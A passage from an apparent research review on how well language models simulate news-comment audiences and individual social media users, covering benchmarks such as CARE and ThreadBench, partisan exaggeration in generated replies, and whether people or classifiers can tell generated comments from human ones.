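Wen and colleagues used large commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their benchmark, CARE, contains 9,947 real comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19, from 207 Reddit communities. The researchers chose posts from 2020 that linked to a news article and had at least ten comments. They took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post. The comments therefore show what each community upvoted, which may differ from what its members typically wrote.

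For each post, the model wrote three comments, one per prompt, from the headline and the first 500 characters of the article. One prompt left out the community's name, another included it, and the third included the name and the community's self-description and asked the model to reason before commenting.

GPT-5 then labelled each comment, real or generated, with one adjective for its tone, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". The researchers grouped the adjectives into negative, positive, and neutral or mixed attitudes. Three people checked 207 of the labels, and the team reports an acceptance rate of 96.6 percent. But they were judging labels GPT-5 had already chosen, which makes agreement easier than if they had chosen their own. Some of the grouping is also debatable. For example, "worried" counts as negative but "concerned" counts as neutral.

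The researchers first averaged attitudes across all of each community's posts and ranked the communities from most negative to most positive. Including the community's name in the prompt brought the ranking based on generated comments much closer to the real one, especially with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model had evidently learned something about which communities tend to be negative.

The attitude hit rate is the share of generated comments whose attitude matches the community's reaction to the same story. Naming the community hardly helped, raising the rate from 0.59 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and lowering it from 0.63 to 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models did much better than picking a tone at random, which scored 0.40. They were not far below the most upvoted real comment, which scored only 0.68 because members of a community disagree.

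Both results can be true because a community's average reaction doesn't depend on which reaction goes with which story. For example, a local forum might react with anger to news of shop closures and with relief to news of vaccines, and see equally many stories of each kind. If a model generated relieved replies to the closures and angry replies to the vaccines, its average would match the forum's exactly, even though its reaction to every story was wrong. A model can use a community's name to predict roughly how its members usually sound, but to predict their reaction to a particular event, it also has to infer what the event means to them.

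Sarcasm is an example of this. Longer prompts brought the models' overall rate of sarcasm close to the real one, but did not make them better at using it in the right places. About 22 percent of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was sarcastic 35 percent of the time without the community's name, 28 percent with it, and 22.5 percent with the longest prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 37 to 30 to 22 percent. Yet the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments whose tone matched any of the real comments on the same post fell from 36 to 31 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's started and ended at 31 percent.

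Wen and colleagues credit the reasoning step with correcting the amount of sarcasm, but the longest prompt, which included that step, was also the only one to state that the news was from 2020 and ask for a reaction from that time. A model that mistakes a hopeful forecast from March 2020 for current news is likely to reply sarcastically, so the date alone may have removed some of the sarcasm.

One of their measures does seem to show that including the community's name helped with individual stories. The researchers ranked all posts by how positive the reactions were and compared the real ranking with the generated one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when the prompt included the name. Perfect agreement would be 1, and the most upvoted real comment reached 0.57. But this ranking combines posts from all 207 communities, so generating gloomier replies for the gloomier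 communities will raise the correlation even if the model is no better at predicting reactions to individual stories. Ranking posts within each community would be a stricter test.

The models were also biased towards negativity. When the real reaction to a story was neutral or positive, the generated comment was on average clearly more negative. When the real reaction was negative, the average error was close to zero. Random guessing was also too negative on the first kind of story, because it was often wrong, but it was too positive by the same amount on the second kind, whereas the models erred mostly towards negativity. The name reduced this bias in Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost half.

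The hit rates are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a program that always answers "negative". If most reactions to pandemic news were negative, such a program would score well without processing any text.

The name didn't help every community either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved the match in tone for 79 communities and worsened it for 85. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved the match for 95 and worsened it for 75. Going from no information to the longest prompt improved the match for 71 communities and worsened it for 103 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same change improved it for 88 and worsened it for 88. Wen and colleagues suggest that community prompts may serve some groups worse than others, but don't identify which.

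Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The researchers took at most one post per community per month, so each community has about eleven posts, and a single comment can change its score by about nine percentage points. Running the same prompt twice would also raise some communities' scores and lower others. With only one generated comment per post, the study can't separate chance from the effect of the name. It also can't show whether the model would reproduce the disagreements within a community if it wrote a hundred comments.

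The age of the news is another problem. Both models came out years after 2020, so their training data may include the articles, later accounts of the pandemic and the Reddit threads. That would probably make their predictions better than they would be for new articles. It could also make them worse, if a model's replies to an early story use information that people only learned later.

### Why some models are too positive and others too negative

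The two studies' results conflict partly because they used different models. In the Spanish study, the share of negative replies ranged from 3 to 71 percent across models given identical prompts, so it makes little sense to call language models in general too positive or too negative.

The prompts also suggest different moods. The Spanish prompt suggested emotions other than anger. Wen and colleagues asked for a "Reddit-style comment", and Reddit has a reputation for sarcasm, which a model can easily exaggerate. Neither team tested the other's prompt on its own models, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the wording.

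Negative sentiment is different from hostility. The larger Mistral was more negative than the Spanish readers but wrote only six hateful replies. A model can call a fare rise deeply disappointing without insulting anybody, so a simulated audience can be more negative than the real one and still be less hostile.

The same model can err in both directions, depending on what the prompt includes about the user. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political posts on X from the 2024 US election, playing 1,186 real users who had replied to the same posts. When the prompt included only the user's political leaning, a DeepSeek model playing Republicans wrote recognisably Republican replies about 45 percent of the time. When the prompt instead included the user's profile and some past posts, it did so 95 percent of the time.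 For users with no clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent.

The replies also became more toxic and used more partisan hashtags and emojis, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration. The model identifies a person's recognisable traits from their posts and then puts them into every reply. The researchers attribute this to the way models are trained rather than to the prompt, but their results show that the prompt determines how strong the effect is.

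Evidence from other datasets is mixed. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), which covers posts in English and German, found that generated posts leaned towards positive emotions and that prompted models wrote unnaturally complex sentences. Fine-tuning helped more consistently than in the Spanish study, bringing models closer to human writing on every measure.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, report the opposite bias. They tested the much older Gemini 1.0 Pro on a science forum and concluded that it wrote with too much anger and too little joy. But their statistics seem to contradict this. They subtracted the generated scores from the real ones, and the average difference was negative for joy and positive for anger, which would mean the generated comments had more joy and less anger than the real ones.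 Unless they reversed a sign, the study does not support a negativity bias.

### Newer models and mixed crowds

A newer benchmark, *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compares whole discussions. It uses 9,817 Reddit threads, 1,000 of them about news, and measures twelve properties of each thread, including how similar the comments are to one another, how often people disagree, how polite they are, how much comment length varies and how deep the replies go. A simulator passes on a property if two statistical tests find no significant difference between 150 generated threads and 150 real ones. Real threads compared with other real threads passed 94 percent of the time.

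On news, two existing simulators passed the tests for at most two of the twelve properties, even with the newer models gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one of them, OASIS, no agent replied to another comment, while 46 percent of the real comments were replies to other comments. OASIS agents also opened with agreement more often than real users did.

The researchers' own method did much better. One model reads a real discussion and plans a new one, and another writes the comments. On news, the method passed on nine properties with gpt-5.4-mini and seven with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only four with the older gpt-4o-mini. So newer models do help when the method gives them enough material. Even with a real thread to learn from, gpt-5.4-mini still failed on three properties: the shares of polite, neutral and impolite comments.

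These scores don't show that the method could predict a discussion, because its planner needs a real thread under the same post, and no such thread exists before publication. The method copies the real thread's reply structure and comment lengths. It also writes up to three drafts and combines the parts that score best on the benchmark's own measures. With a single draft, gpt-5.4-mini passed on seven properties and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on three.

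Another approach is to use several models, on the theory that different models make different mistakes. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares comments from 35 models with real YouTube comments, including 518,700 on news videos. The real comments date from 2018 and 2019, before AI-written comments were common. The study measures variety, but it can't show whether the models reproduce hostility because the researchers removed toxic comments.

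Real comments were more varied than generated ones in topic, wording and tone. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings of a single model made almost no difference. Using about 15 models per video made the generated comments more varied, as did assigning topics or moods, such as technical comparisons or jokes. The researchers took these topics and moods from the real comments, so the models had information from the comments they were being compared with. In a smaller test on newer videos, a model proposed the topics and moods instead, and the gap between generated and real comments stayed about the same.

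Each added model reduces the average similarity between comments by less than the one before. Suppose two comments by the same model have an average similarity of 0.5, and two comments by different models 0.4. If *K* models each write an equal share of a large set, two randomly chosen comments come from the same model with probability 1/*K*, so their average similarity is 0.4 + 0.1/*K*. It falls from 0.5 with one model to 0.45 with two and 0.42 with five, but fifteen models only reduce it to 0.407. It can't fall below 0.4, because comments by different models also resemble one another. Tripto and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. They also found that models from the same company are more alike than models from different companies.

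Small sets of generated comments were sometimes as varied as real ones, or more so, but their variety fell faster than that of real comments as the sets grew. Someone who reads ten generated comments under a story may therefore see a convincing range of opinion, then find mostly repetition in the next two hundred.

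## Predicting what a particular user would reply

Researchers test whether a model can predict a particular user's reply by giving it that user's earlier posts and the item they were answering, then comparing its reply with the one the user actually posted. Schwager, Münker and colleagues call this task Conditioned Comment Prediction in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, the study that based its biographies on real users.

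### The hidden reply

The team used English and German posts on X, and comments on the news site of RTL, Luxembourg's main broadcaster. For each language, they fine-tuned models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. They kept up to 30 of each user's latest interactions, each a post or article and the user's reply to it. They hid the last reply, which left the model with 3 to 29 earlier interactions as examples. The three models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, have about 8 billion parameters each.

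The researchers scored the predictions in several ways. Embedding distance measures how far apart two replies are in meaning, from 0 (the same) to 2, using lists of numbers like those MAUVE uses. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores from 0 to 1 how many of the generated words and short phrases also occur in the real reply. The length ratio is the generated text's length divided by the real text's, so 1 is ideal.

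One post complained that Skittles had gone "completely woke". The real user replied, "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why. Pathetic". The fine-tuned Llama wrote, "Now I know why I never liked them", a distance of only 0.08 from the real reply. Another post joked about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied, "Story of my life." The fine-tuned model wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job", a distance of 0.58.

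When the prompt included both a biography and past posts, fine-tuning raised Llama's BLEU in English from 0.053 to 0.083 and reduced the average distance between its predictions and the real replies from 0.420 to 0.397. One real user told a politician, "You are in way over your head", and the untuned model predicted, "He's a puppet". The prediction matched the reply's hostility but made a different point, and its distance of 0.39 is about typical.

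### Biographies and past posts

Schwager and colleagues also varied what Llama received about each English-speaking user. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

| Information about the user | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 → 1.00 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 → 0.94 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
| Past posts | 1.12 → 1.09 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Biography and past posts | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

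Past posts show an untuned model both what a reply on X looks like and what the user thinks. A biography shows only what the user thinks, so the untuned model given only a biography wrote replies almost five times too long. Fine-tuning teaches the model the format, after which a biography alone works fairly well. But the biography is a summary of the same posts, so adding it barely changes the distance score when a fine-tuned model already has the posts (0.399 without it, 0.397 with it). It may still help slightly with wording, since BLEU rose from 0.077 to 0.083. A biography based on an interview could contain things the user never posted, so this experiment doesn't show that such a biography would be redundant.

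The fine-tuned model that was given no information about the user scored 0.418, about the same as the untuned model with both a biography and past posts. Adding all the information about the user improved the fine-tuned model by only 0.021. Most of the gain in the table therefore seems to come from learning how people on X reply, and only a little from learning about the individual.

It would be useful to also test the model with a stranger's posts. If they worked nearly as well as the user's own, the untuned model was mostly copying the format. Schwager and colleagues suggest using generic examples when a user's posts are unavailable, but they didn't test that. They found that the fine-tuned model's word overlap kept rising as they added posts, with no clear plateau by 29 posts, so longer histories might help more.

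An earlier study from the same group, *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026), had a much better result in English. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model raised BLEU for replies from 0.019 to 0.239. However, the researchers used only the most active users and removed posts under 32 characters, so short replies like "LOL" could not lower the model's score. The model had not seen the test replies, but it may have been trained on other posts by the same users. In German, the same method reached only 0.021.

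Münker and colleagues also predicted whether a user would reply at all, with about 97 percent accuracy in English and 70 percent in German. They assumed that users had chosen to ignore every post they didn't reply to. But a user may never have seen some of those posts, so the English result could partly reflect which posts each user saw.

### The right form with the wrong meaning

Fine-tuning can make a reply look more like the user's while moving it further from what the user meant. In Luxembourgish, it improved Llama's length ratio from 1.29 to 0.90 and Ministral's from 2.98 to 1.08. But Llama's embedding distance rose from 0.579 to 0.605, and the other two models' distances also rose. An embedding model built for Luxembourgish confirmed this drift. Schwager and colleagues think the models were too weak in Luxembourgish before fine-tuning, so they learned the form of a comment but not its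 content. In German, fine-tuning improved BLEU but barely changed embedding distance.

The scores for different languages are not directly comparable, because RTL's commenters were answering whole articles and moderators had removed abusive comments. This doesn't affect the comparison of scores before and after fine-tuning, which used the same Luxembourgish test users.

A similar problem appears in English when researchers score opinions instead of general similarity. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) predicted comments from six sources, including 43,000 YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos. A language model judged how well each prediction matched the real comment's main points, such as its stance and emotion. Ordinary fine-tuning on real replies scored worst overall. The fine-tuned model matched users' tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

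That is a plausible result of training a model on exact wording. Someone who dislikes a policy may write "bad idea" one day and a sarcastic compliment the next, and a model that copies the words can miss that both express disagreement. HumanLM instead trains a model to infer the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating, and rewards it when these fit the real reply. On the news comments, HumanLM scored 9.6 out of 100, compared with 7.9 for the best alternative.

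Wu and colleagues asked 111 participants to answer a Reddit post themselves and then rate three simulated versions of their answer. HumanLM's versions averaged 6.5 out of 10 for similarity, although the automated judge had given HumanLM only 25.6 out of 100 on posts from the same collection. HumanLM's version was the closest of the three for 41 percent of participants, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The participants had answered questions about their values and style beforehand, which gave the models information that a commenter's old posts may lack.

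In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) also found a conflict between form and content. On X, Reddit and Bluesky, the settings that made generated replies hardest to tell from human writing made them less similar in meaning to the users' real replies. On Reddit, median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 is identical. These settings included examples of the user's own posts, which had improved the distance score in the Trier group's study. The results may differ because Pagan and colleagues chose the settings for how human the text looked.

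### Generative exaggeration

A model can also infer too much from a user's past posts. In the election study by Nudo and colleagues, including past posts made most simulated partisans more consistent, whereas real partisans often write replies that support neither side.

The researchers used a classifier to label each reply −1 for pro-Democratic, 0 for neutral or +1 for pro-Republican. They gave each user a leaning, *C*, on the same scale, based on at least 50 earlier posts. For a set of replies with labels *s*, ideological consistency is

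1 − average of |*C* − *s*| / 2.

Suppose a Republican writes four pro-Republican replies and six neutral ones. The average loss is (4 × 0 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3, so the person's consistency is 0.7. An agent that writes ten pro-Republican replies scores 1, but it imitates this person poorly.

According to counts in the paper's supplement, about 48 percent of the real replies were neutral. The larger DeepSeek model wrote 54 percent neutral replies when it had only each user's leaning, but less than 8 percent when it had the user's name, profile text and 30 past posts. The larger Gemini model exaggerated less, with 36 percent neutral replies. Extra information can therefore make each agent easier to recognise as a partisan but the whole audience less realistic.

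The models also overused partisan symbols. Among replies classed as pro-Democratic, 13 percent of real replies contained an emoji and 4 percent contained a hashtag. For the larger Mistral model with past posts, both figures were about 51 percent. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did.

About 5 percent of the users' real replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. When given only a user's political leaning, all the models wrote few toxic replies. When given the user's past posts, they wrote more, and Google's models exceeded the human rate. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. Most models' replies tended to be more toxic than the user's typical post, and those of Google's smaller model were often at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30.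 However, people may be ruder in an argument than in their other posts, so the fairest comparison is with the user's real reply.

Part of Nudo and colleagues' evidence that the models caricatured the right more than the left is that they overused hashtags slightly more in pro-Republican replies. But the counts of replies suggest the opposite. Given users' past posts, DeepSeek wrote 63 percent pro-Democratic replies, compared with 20 percent among the real replies, while its share of pro-Republican replies was 29 percent, close to the real 32 percent. Perhaps many of the users being simulated leaned Democratic but often wrote neutral replies, which the model turned into partisan ones. These counts show how often the agents took a side, not how crude each reply was, so which side the models distort more may depend on the measure.

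Survey-based agents also exaggerate partisan hostility, even before they interact with other agents. Michailidis and colleagues had agents rate both parties from 0 to 100 and compared the gap between the ratings with the gap in the real respondents' answers. With full personas, the agents' gap was 15 points wider. Removing the statements about whom the agent loves and hates brought it back to the survey's value, but the agents still described nearly everyone in the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean until the researchers also removed the party label.

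These findings can be reconciled with the Spanish study, where untuned models wrote almost no hate speech. Its agents were invented readers with no political views or past posts. Nudo and colleagues' agents were partisans in an election, and they too were mild until the prompt included real posts, some of them toxic. Toxicity is also a much broader category than hate speech. A safety-trained model seems to be mild by default, but examples of rudeness can make it ruder than the person it is imitating.

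### How predictable people are

A low score can mean that the model is poor or that the person is hard to predict. Someone who writes "LOL" under a story today might ignore the same story tomorrow or write a paragraph about it, depending on mood, free time or a recent conversation.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated a limit for the next word in a person's posts. They studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. Given a user's earlier text, the average uncertainty about the next word, *h*, was about 6.6 bits, equivalent to picking at random from 2^6.6, or about 97, words. A result called Fano's inequality converts this into Π, the largest share of words that any method could guess correctly from that text:

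*h* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the size of the user's vocabulary, typically about 5,000 words. For *h* = 6.6, Π is about 54 percent, and the average across users was 53 percent. Adding the contacts' posts raised the estimated limit to 64 percent.

If a method guessed each word correctly with a probability of 0.53, independently of the others, it would get a whole ten-word reply right about once in 570 attempts. Exact prediction is therefore hopeless. But the limit applies only to predictions made from those posts, and a model that also has the article may do better. The limit is also a poor measure of how predictable opinions are, since "bad idea" and "not a good start" share no words but express the same view.

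*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistent people's opinions are by asking 1,052 Americans the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. In an update of the study with newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 72.8 percent of the original answers when given a two-hour interview and other survey answers from each person. With demographic details alone, it predicted 60.4 percent, barely more than the 59.3 percent achieved by always choosing the most common answer. The interview and survey answers therefore let the model close about two-thirds of the gap between always choosing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

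A good model's accuracy can exceed even this consistency between a person's own answers. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question 80 percent of the time. Two of their answers match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time.

None of the reply-prediction studies made the equivalent measurement, which would be to ask the same people to reply to the same story twice. Researchers could then compare three average distances from a user's first reply: to the same user's second reply (*d*_self), to the model's reply (*d*_model), and to a stranger's reply to the same story (*d*_stranger). The share of the user's individuality that the model captures is roughly

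(*d*_stranger − *d*_model) / (*d*_stranger − *d*_self).

Suppose strangers' replies are 0.45 away from users' actual replies and the model's are 0.40 away. If users' own second replies are 0.35 away, the model has captured half of what makes these users predictable. If their second replies are only 0.10 away, the model has captured a seventh with the same score of 0.40, and most of the error comes from the model or from missing information about the user.

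Researchers should also collect several replies from the model, because a single one may be unusually far from the real reply. When Pagan and colleagues generated 20 replies to each post on X and picked the one closest to the real reply, median similarity was 0.32, compared with 0.19 for single replies from a simpler prompt. This method can't be used for prediction because it requires the real reply, and the best of 20 attempts will score higher partly by luck. A fair test would therefore also use the closest of 20 of the stranger's replies.

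Asking people the same question twice is harder. If they reply again the next day, they may remember and copy their first answer, which makes them look more predictable than they are. After a month the story is old, and they may have changed their minds.

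## Can people or classifiers tell the difference?

A generated reply can differ from what the real user said and still read as if a person wrote it. To find out how often generated text passes as human, researchers mix it with human text and ask people or trained classifiers to tell which is which. People do only a little better than guessing, while classifiers do much better. Statistical comparisons of whole discussions also reveal differences that many readers overlook.

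### Human judges

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people a Reddit post with two versions of the discussion below it, one written by Reddit users and the other by either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The participants knew this and had to pick the human version.

The two versions differed only in their wording. The researchers copied the real thread's reply structure, gave both versions the same invented usernames and pictures, and told the models roughly how many words to write for each comment. They gave the models no personas and asked them only to write like a typical Reddit user who isn't there to help or reassure anyone.

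After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants. The participants correctly picked the human thread 61 percent of the time overall, 66 percent when the other thread came from GPT-4o and 56 percent when it came from Llama. The researchers had expected Llama's threads to pass as human more often, because its training data reportedly include many forum discussions. They suggest that GPT-4o may also sound more polished because OpenAI optimised it as a commercial chatbot.

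Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39 percent exceeds the 30 percent that people often treat as the pass mark of the Turing test. That number comes from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Turing was predicting progress, not defining when a machine becomes indistinguishable from a person. Judges who see two threads, one of them human, and can't tell the difference will be wrong 50 percent of the time. Under the 30 percent rule, a model would pass even if people correctly picked out its threads 70 percent of the time.

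Suppose a participant either recognises the human thread, with probability *r*, or guesses. The share of right answers is then *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, so an accuracy of 61 percent means that participants recognised the human thread in 22 percent of pairs and guessed in the rest. The same calculation gives 32 percent for GPT-4o and 12 percent for Llama. With about 600 judgements per model, the margin of error for accuracy is around four percentage points, so participants probably did slightly better than guessing even against Llama.

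Participants' accuracy didn't improve steadily with thread length, even though longer threads contain more clues. The published statistics imply that participants were right about 49 percent of the time when Llama had written a single comment, 66 percent with eight comments and 55 percent with sixteen. Only the accuracy for eight comments differed clearly from that for one. Participants may have read the longest threads less carefully.

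Afterwards the participants explained how they had spotted the generated threads, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 58 who had got at least 80 percent right. According to the paper's table, 49 percent of these answers mentioned writing that was too formal, polished or robotic, though the paper's text attributes this figure to tone. A lack of typos and slang came up in 21 percent, a lack of personality or too much agreement in 19 percent, and too much explanation in 16 percent. The prompt had asked for some typos and told the models not to agree explicitly, but this evidently didn't remove these habits. Some participants complained that the generated comments were longer, although the target word counts were the same. The researchers suspect that the generated comments had less content in the same number of words.

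These 58 people may not have been especially good judges. Each participant saw about six pairs, so scoring 80 percent required at least five correct answers. If all 203 participants had the same 61 percent chance of getting each pair right, about 51 of them would still have scored that well.

### Casual readers have a harder task

The experiment made the task easier than it would be on a real platform. Participants knew that one thread was fake and could compare it with a real one. The researchers also excluded 46 people who failed the attention checks, one of which included a comment that openly stated it came from an AI assistant. Social media users presumably include people who would overlook such a comment.

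A standard model of perception can roughly estimate how much the comparison helped. It assumes that readers' impressions of how human a thread seems vary from thread to thread, and are on average *d* standard deviations higher for real threads. Someone who sees a real and a generated thread together then picks the real one with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. Someone who sees one thread at a time, with both kinds equally common, is right with probability at most Φ(*d*/2). An accuracy of 61 percent in pairs gives a *d* of about 0.4, which corresponds to at most 58 percent for threads seen one at a time.

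That still assumes the reader considers both possibilities equally likely. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues showed 1,095 people two threads with five replies each and asked them to click every reply they believed came from a bot. Participants classified only 42 percent of the replies correctly, and only two got all ten right.

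The 42 percent score, which looks worse than guessing, depends heavily on how suspicious participants were. Leaving a reply unclicked counted as a judgment that it was human, and bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in the collection the threads came from. If the threads had the same mix, someone who clicked nothing would have scored about 15 percent, and someone who clicked everything about 85 percent. Mostly, participants erred by taking bots for people. Nobody asks readers on a real platform to look for bots, so they would probably suspect even fewer.

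Participants also felt less comfortable with the replies they attributed to bots. Generated text may be unsettling in itself, or participants may have disliked those replies because they thought a bot had written them.

Both experiments with human judges also used models that are now long out of date. The bots in Radivojevic and colleagues' experiment, for example, ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The threads in the Collective Turing Test were about everyday subjects such as food, sport, relationships and software. Discussions of contested news stories contain more anger and sarcasm, which the models might have imitated less well.

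### Trained classifiers

Pagan and colleagues gave nine models descriptions of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum and had them write one-sentence replies as those users. They mixed these with an equal number of human replies, trained a classifier on part of the mixture to tell the two apart, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

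The researchers then tried to make the replies more human-like by changing the prompts, fine-tuning the models and choosing among several drafts. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 70 to 80 percent, still far better than guessing. Replies on X were the hardest to recognise. A model with 70 billion parameters was about as easy to detect as models a tenth of its size.

To see what distinguished the generated replies from human ones, the team trained a second classifier on measurable features such as word length, emojis and toxicity. At first, the generated replies on X stood out mainly by their hashtags and emojis. The improved replies got these right, but average word length then became the most important sign on all three platforms, and differences in emotion and toxicity also persisted.

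A classifier can succeed where readers fail because small differences form a pattern over thousands of comments. Someone reading a single comment won't notice that its words are slightly longer than usual or that its emotion is slightly off. Pagan and colleagues therefore argue that passing a test with human judges may reflect the limits of human perception more than the quality of the text.

A classifier that is only modestly accurate on single replies can be more accurate when it examines many from the same source. Suppose it is right 75 percent of the time, and its errors on different replies are independent. If it classifies nine replies from the same source and takes the majority result, it will be right about 95 percent of the time. In practice, one model's replies share many features, so the errors are not independent and the improvement will be smaller. But a synthetic audience of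 several hundred agents provides far more evidence than the one or two replies a reader might look at.

However, the classifier was trained on replies from the same models and platforms it was tested on, so it might do worse with a model that was not in its training data. Most of the nine models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the accuracy for today's leading models could be quite different.

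*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* tested whether classifiers could distinguish between replies on X written by people, by a prompted Qwen3 model, and by the same model after fine-tuning. The model had three of the user's earlier replies to work from. Guessing among the three categories would produce a macro F1 score of about 0.33, and the best classifier scored 0.70 in English and 0.73 in German.

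The classifier recognised prompted replies most reliably, with F1 scores of 0.80 in English and 0.83 in German. It scored 0.64 and 0.69 on fine-tuned replies and 0.65 and 0.67 on human replies, so it presumably often confused the two. A much simpler classifier, which only considered which words a reply contained, did almost as well on the prompted replies, scoring 0.78 and 0.83.

Fine-tuning clearly made this model's writing harder to recognise. But in experiments by Pagan and colleagues, it made some models harder to detect and others easier, so the result for a single model with 8 billion parameters may not apply to other models.

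### Sounding human and saying the same thing

This kind of classifier assesses how a reply is written, not whether it matches what the person actually said. Pagan and colleagues found that the replies hardest to detect were also further from the real ones in meaning.

Suppose a commuter responds to the fare rise with "So I pay more to stand on a platform." A model might write, "It is unacceptable to charge passengers more after a month of cancellations," which makes much the same point but reads like a press release. It might instead write "lol they have trains now?", which could easily be a real comment but makes a different point from the commuter's.

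The researchers measured closeness in meaning by cosine similarity. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the generated and the real reply, it is

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the median similarity to the real replies under four conditions. In the last two, each model wrote 20 replies to every post and the researchers picked one, either the closest in meaning to the real reply or the one that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human.

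| Platform | Prompt with persona | Settings that were hardest to detect | Closest in meaning of 20 replies | Most human-looking of 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| X | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Similarity falls by 0.02 to 0.06 from the first column to the second. The replies that looked most human were much less similar to the real replies than the closest of the 20 were. Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between sounding human and matching what people mean.

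Their figures suggest that sounding human and matching the meaning are almost unrelated, rather than opposed. The two ways of picking a reply chose the same one in about 5 to 10 percent of cases. Random choice would produce 5 percent, and if the two qualities were opposed, the methods should have agreed less often than that. Picking the most human-looking reply also lowered similarity little or not at all compared with the same settings without picking. Similarity went from 0.16 to 0.17 on X, from 0.20 to 0.19 on Reddit and from 0.28 to 0.32 on Bluesky.

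Some of the loss in the second column may also come from the measure. A reply that restates the post is on the same subject as almost any real reply, so it can get a fair score without predicting anything. Real users often make a joke or go off on a tangent. A model that learns to do the same will usually make a different joke, so its similarity score falls even though it behaves more realistically.

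Similarity stayed low in every condition that didn't use the real reply. Making a simulated user sound more convincing doesn't necessarily make its opinions more accurate.

### Whole discussions

A generated thread can be unrealistic even if every comment in it is fine, so ThreadBench, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, compares twelve properties of whole discussions. Across eight subjects, including cameras, films, health and news, the team's own generator, ThreadPDG, passed on 58 to 100 percent of the properties with two newer models and 17 to 42 percent with the older gpt-4o-mini. The earlier simulators OASIS and SynthPAI passed on 0 to 17 percent with any of the models. News was among the harder subjects for ThreadPDG.

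The earlier simulators could fail badly, as they did when a Reddit user asked whether a monitor is better than a TV for gaming. OASIS produced 14 comments, most around 70 words long. All 14 mentioned a desk, and three opened with the same sentence. SynthPAI produced 80 comments, of which 31 began with "yep" or "yeah". The real users asked a question back, joked about the technical terms and told a story about their budget.

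A pass means only that two statistical tests found no significant difference. The first, the Mann–Whitney U test, checks whether the values in one set of threads tend to be higher. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks for the value at which the two sets differ most in the share of threads at or below it. If this largest gap is *D* and each set contains *n* threads, the test reports a difference when *D* exceeds about

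1.36 × √(2/*n*).

The limit is about 16 percentage points with 150 threads in each set, the number in ThreadBench. It would be 43 points with 20 threads and 6 with 1,000. Suppose that 30 percent of real threads and 40 percent of generated ones contain no disagreement. The second test would usually miss this ten-point gap with 150 threads but almost always detect it with 1,000, even though the generator would be equally realistic in both cases. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of threads grows, the chance of passing falls to zero unless the generated and real distributions are identical. A pass rate of 92 percent is therefore a result for 150 threads, and a more demanding comparison could produce a much lower one. The sizes of the differences, which the team also reports, better show how close the match is.

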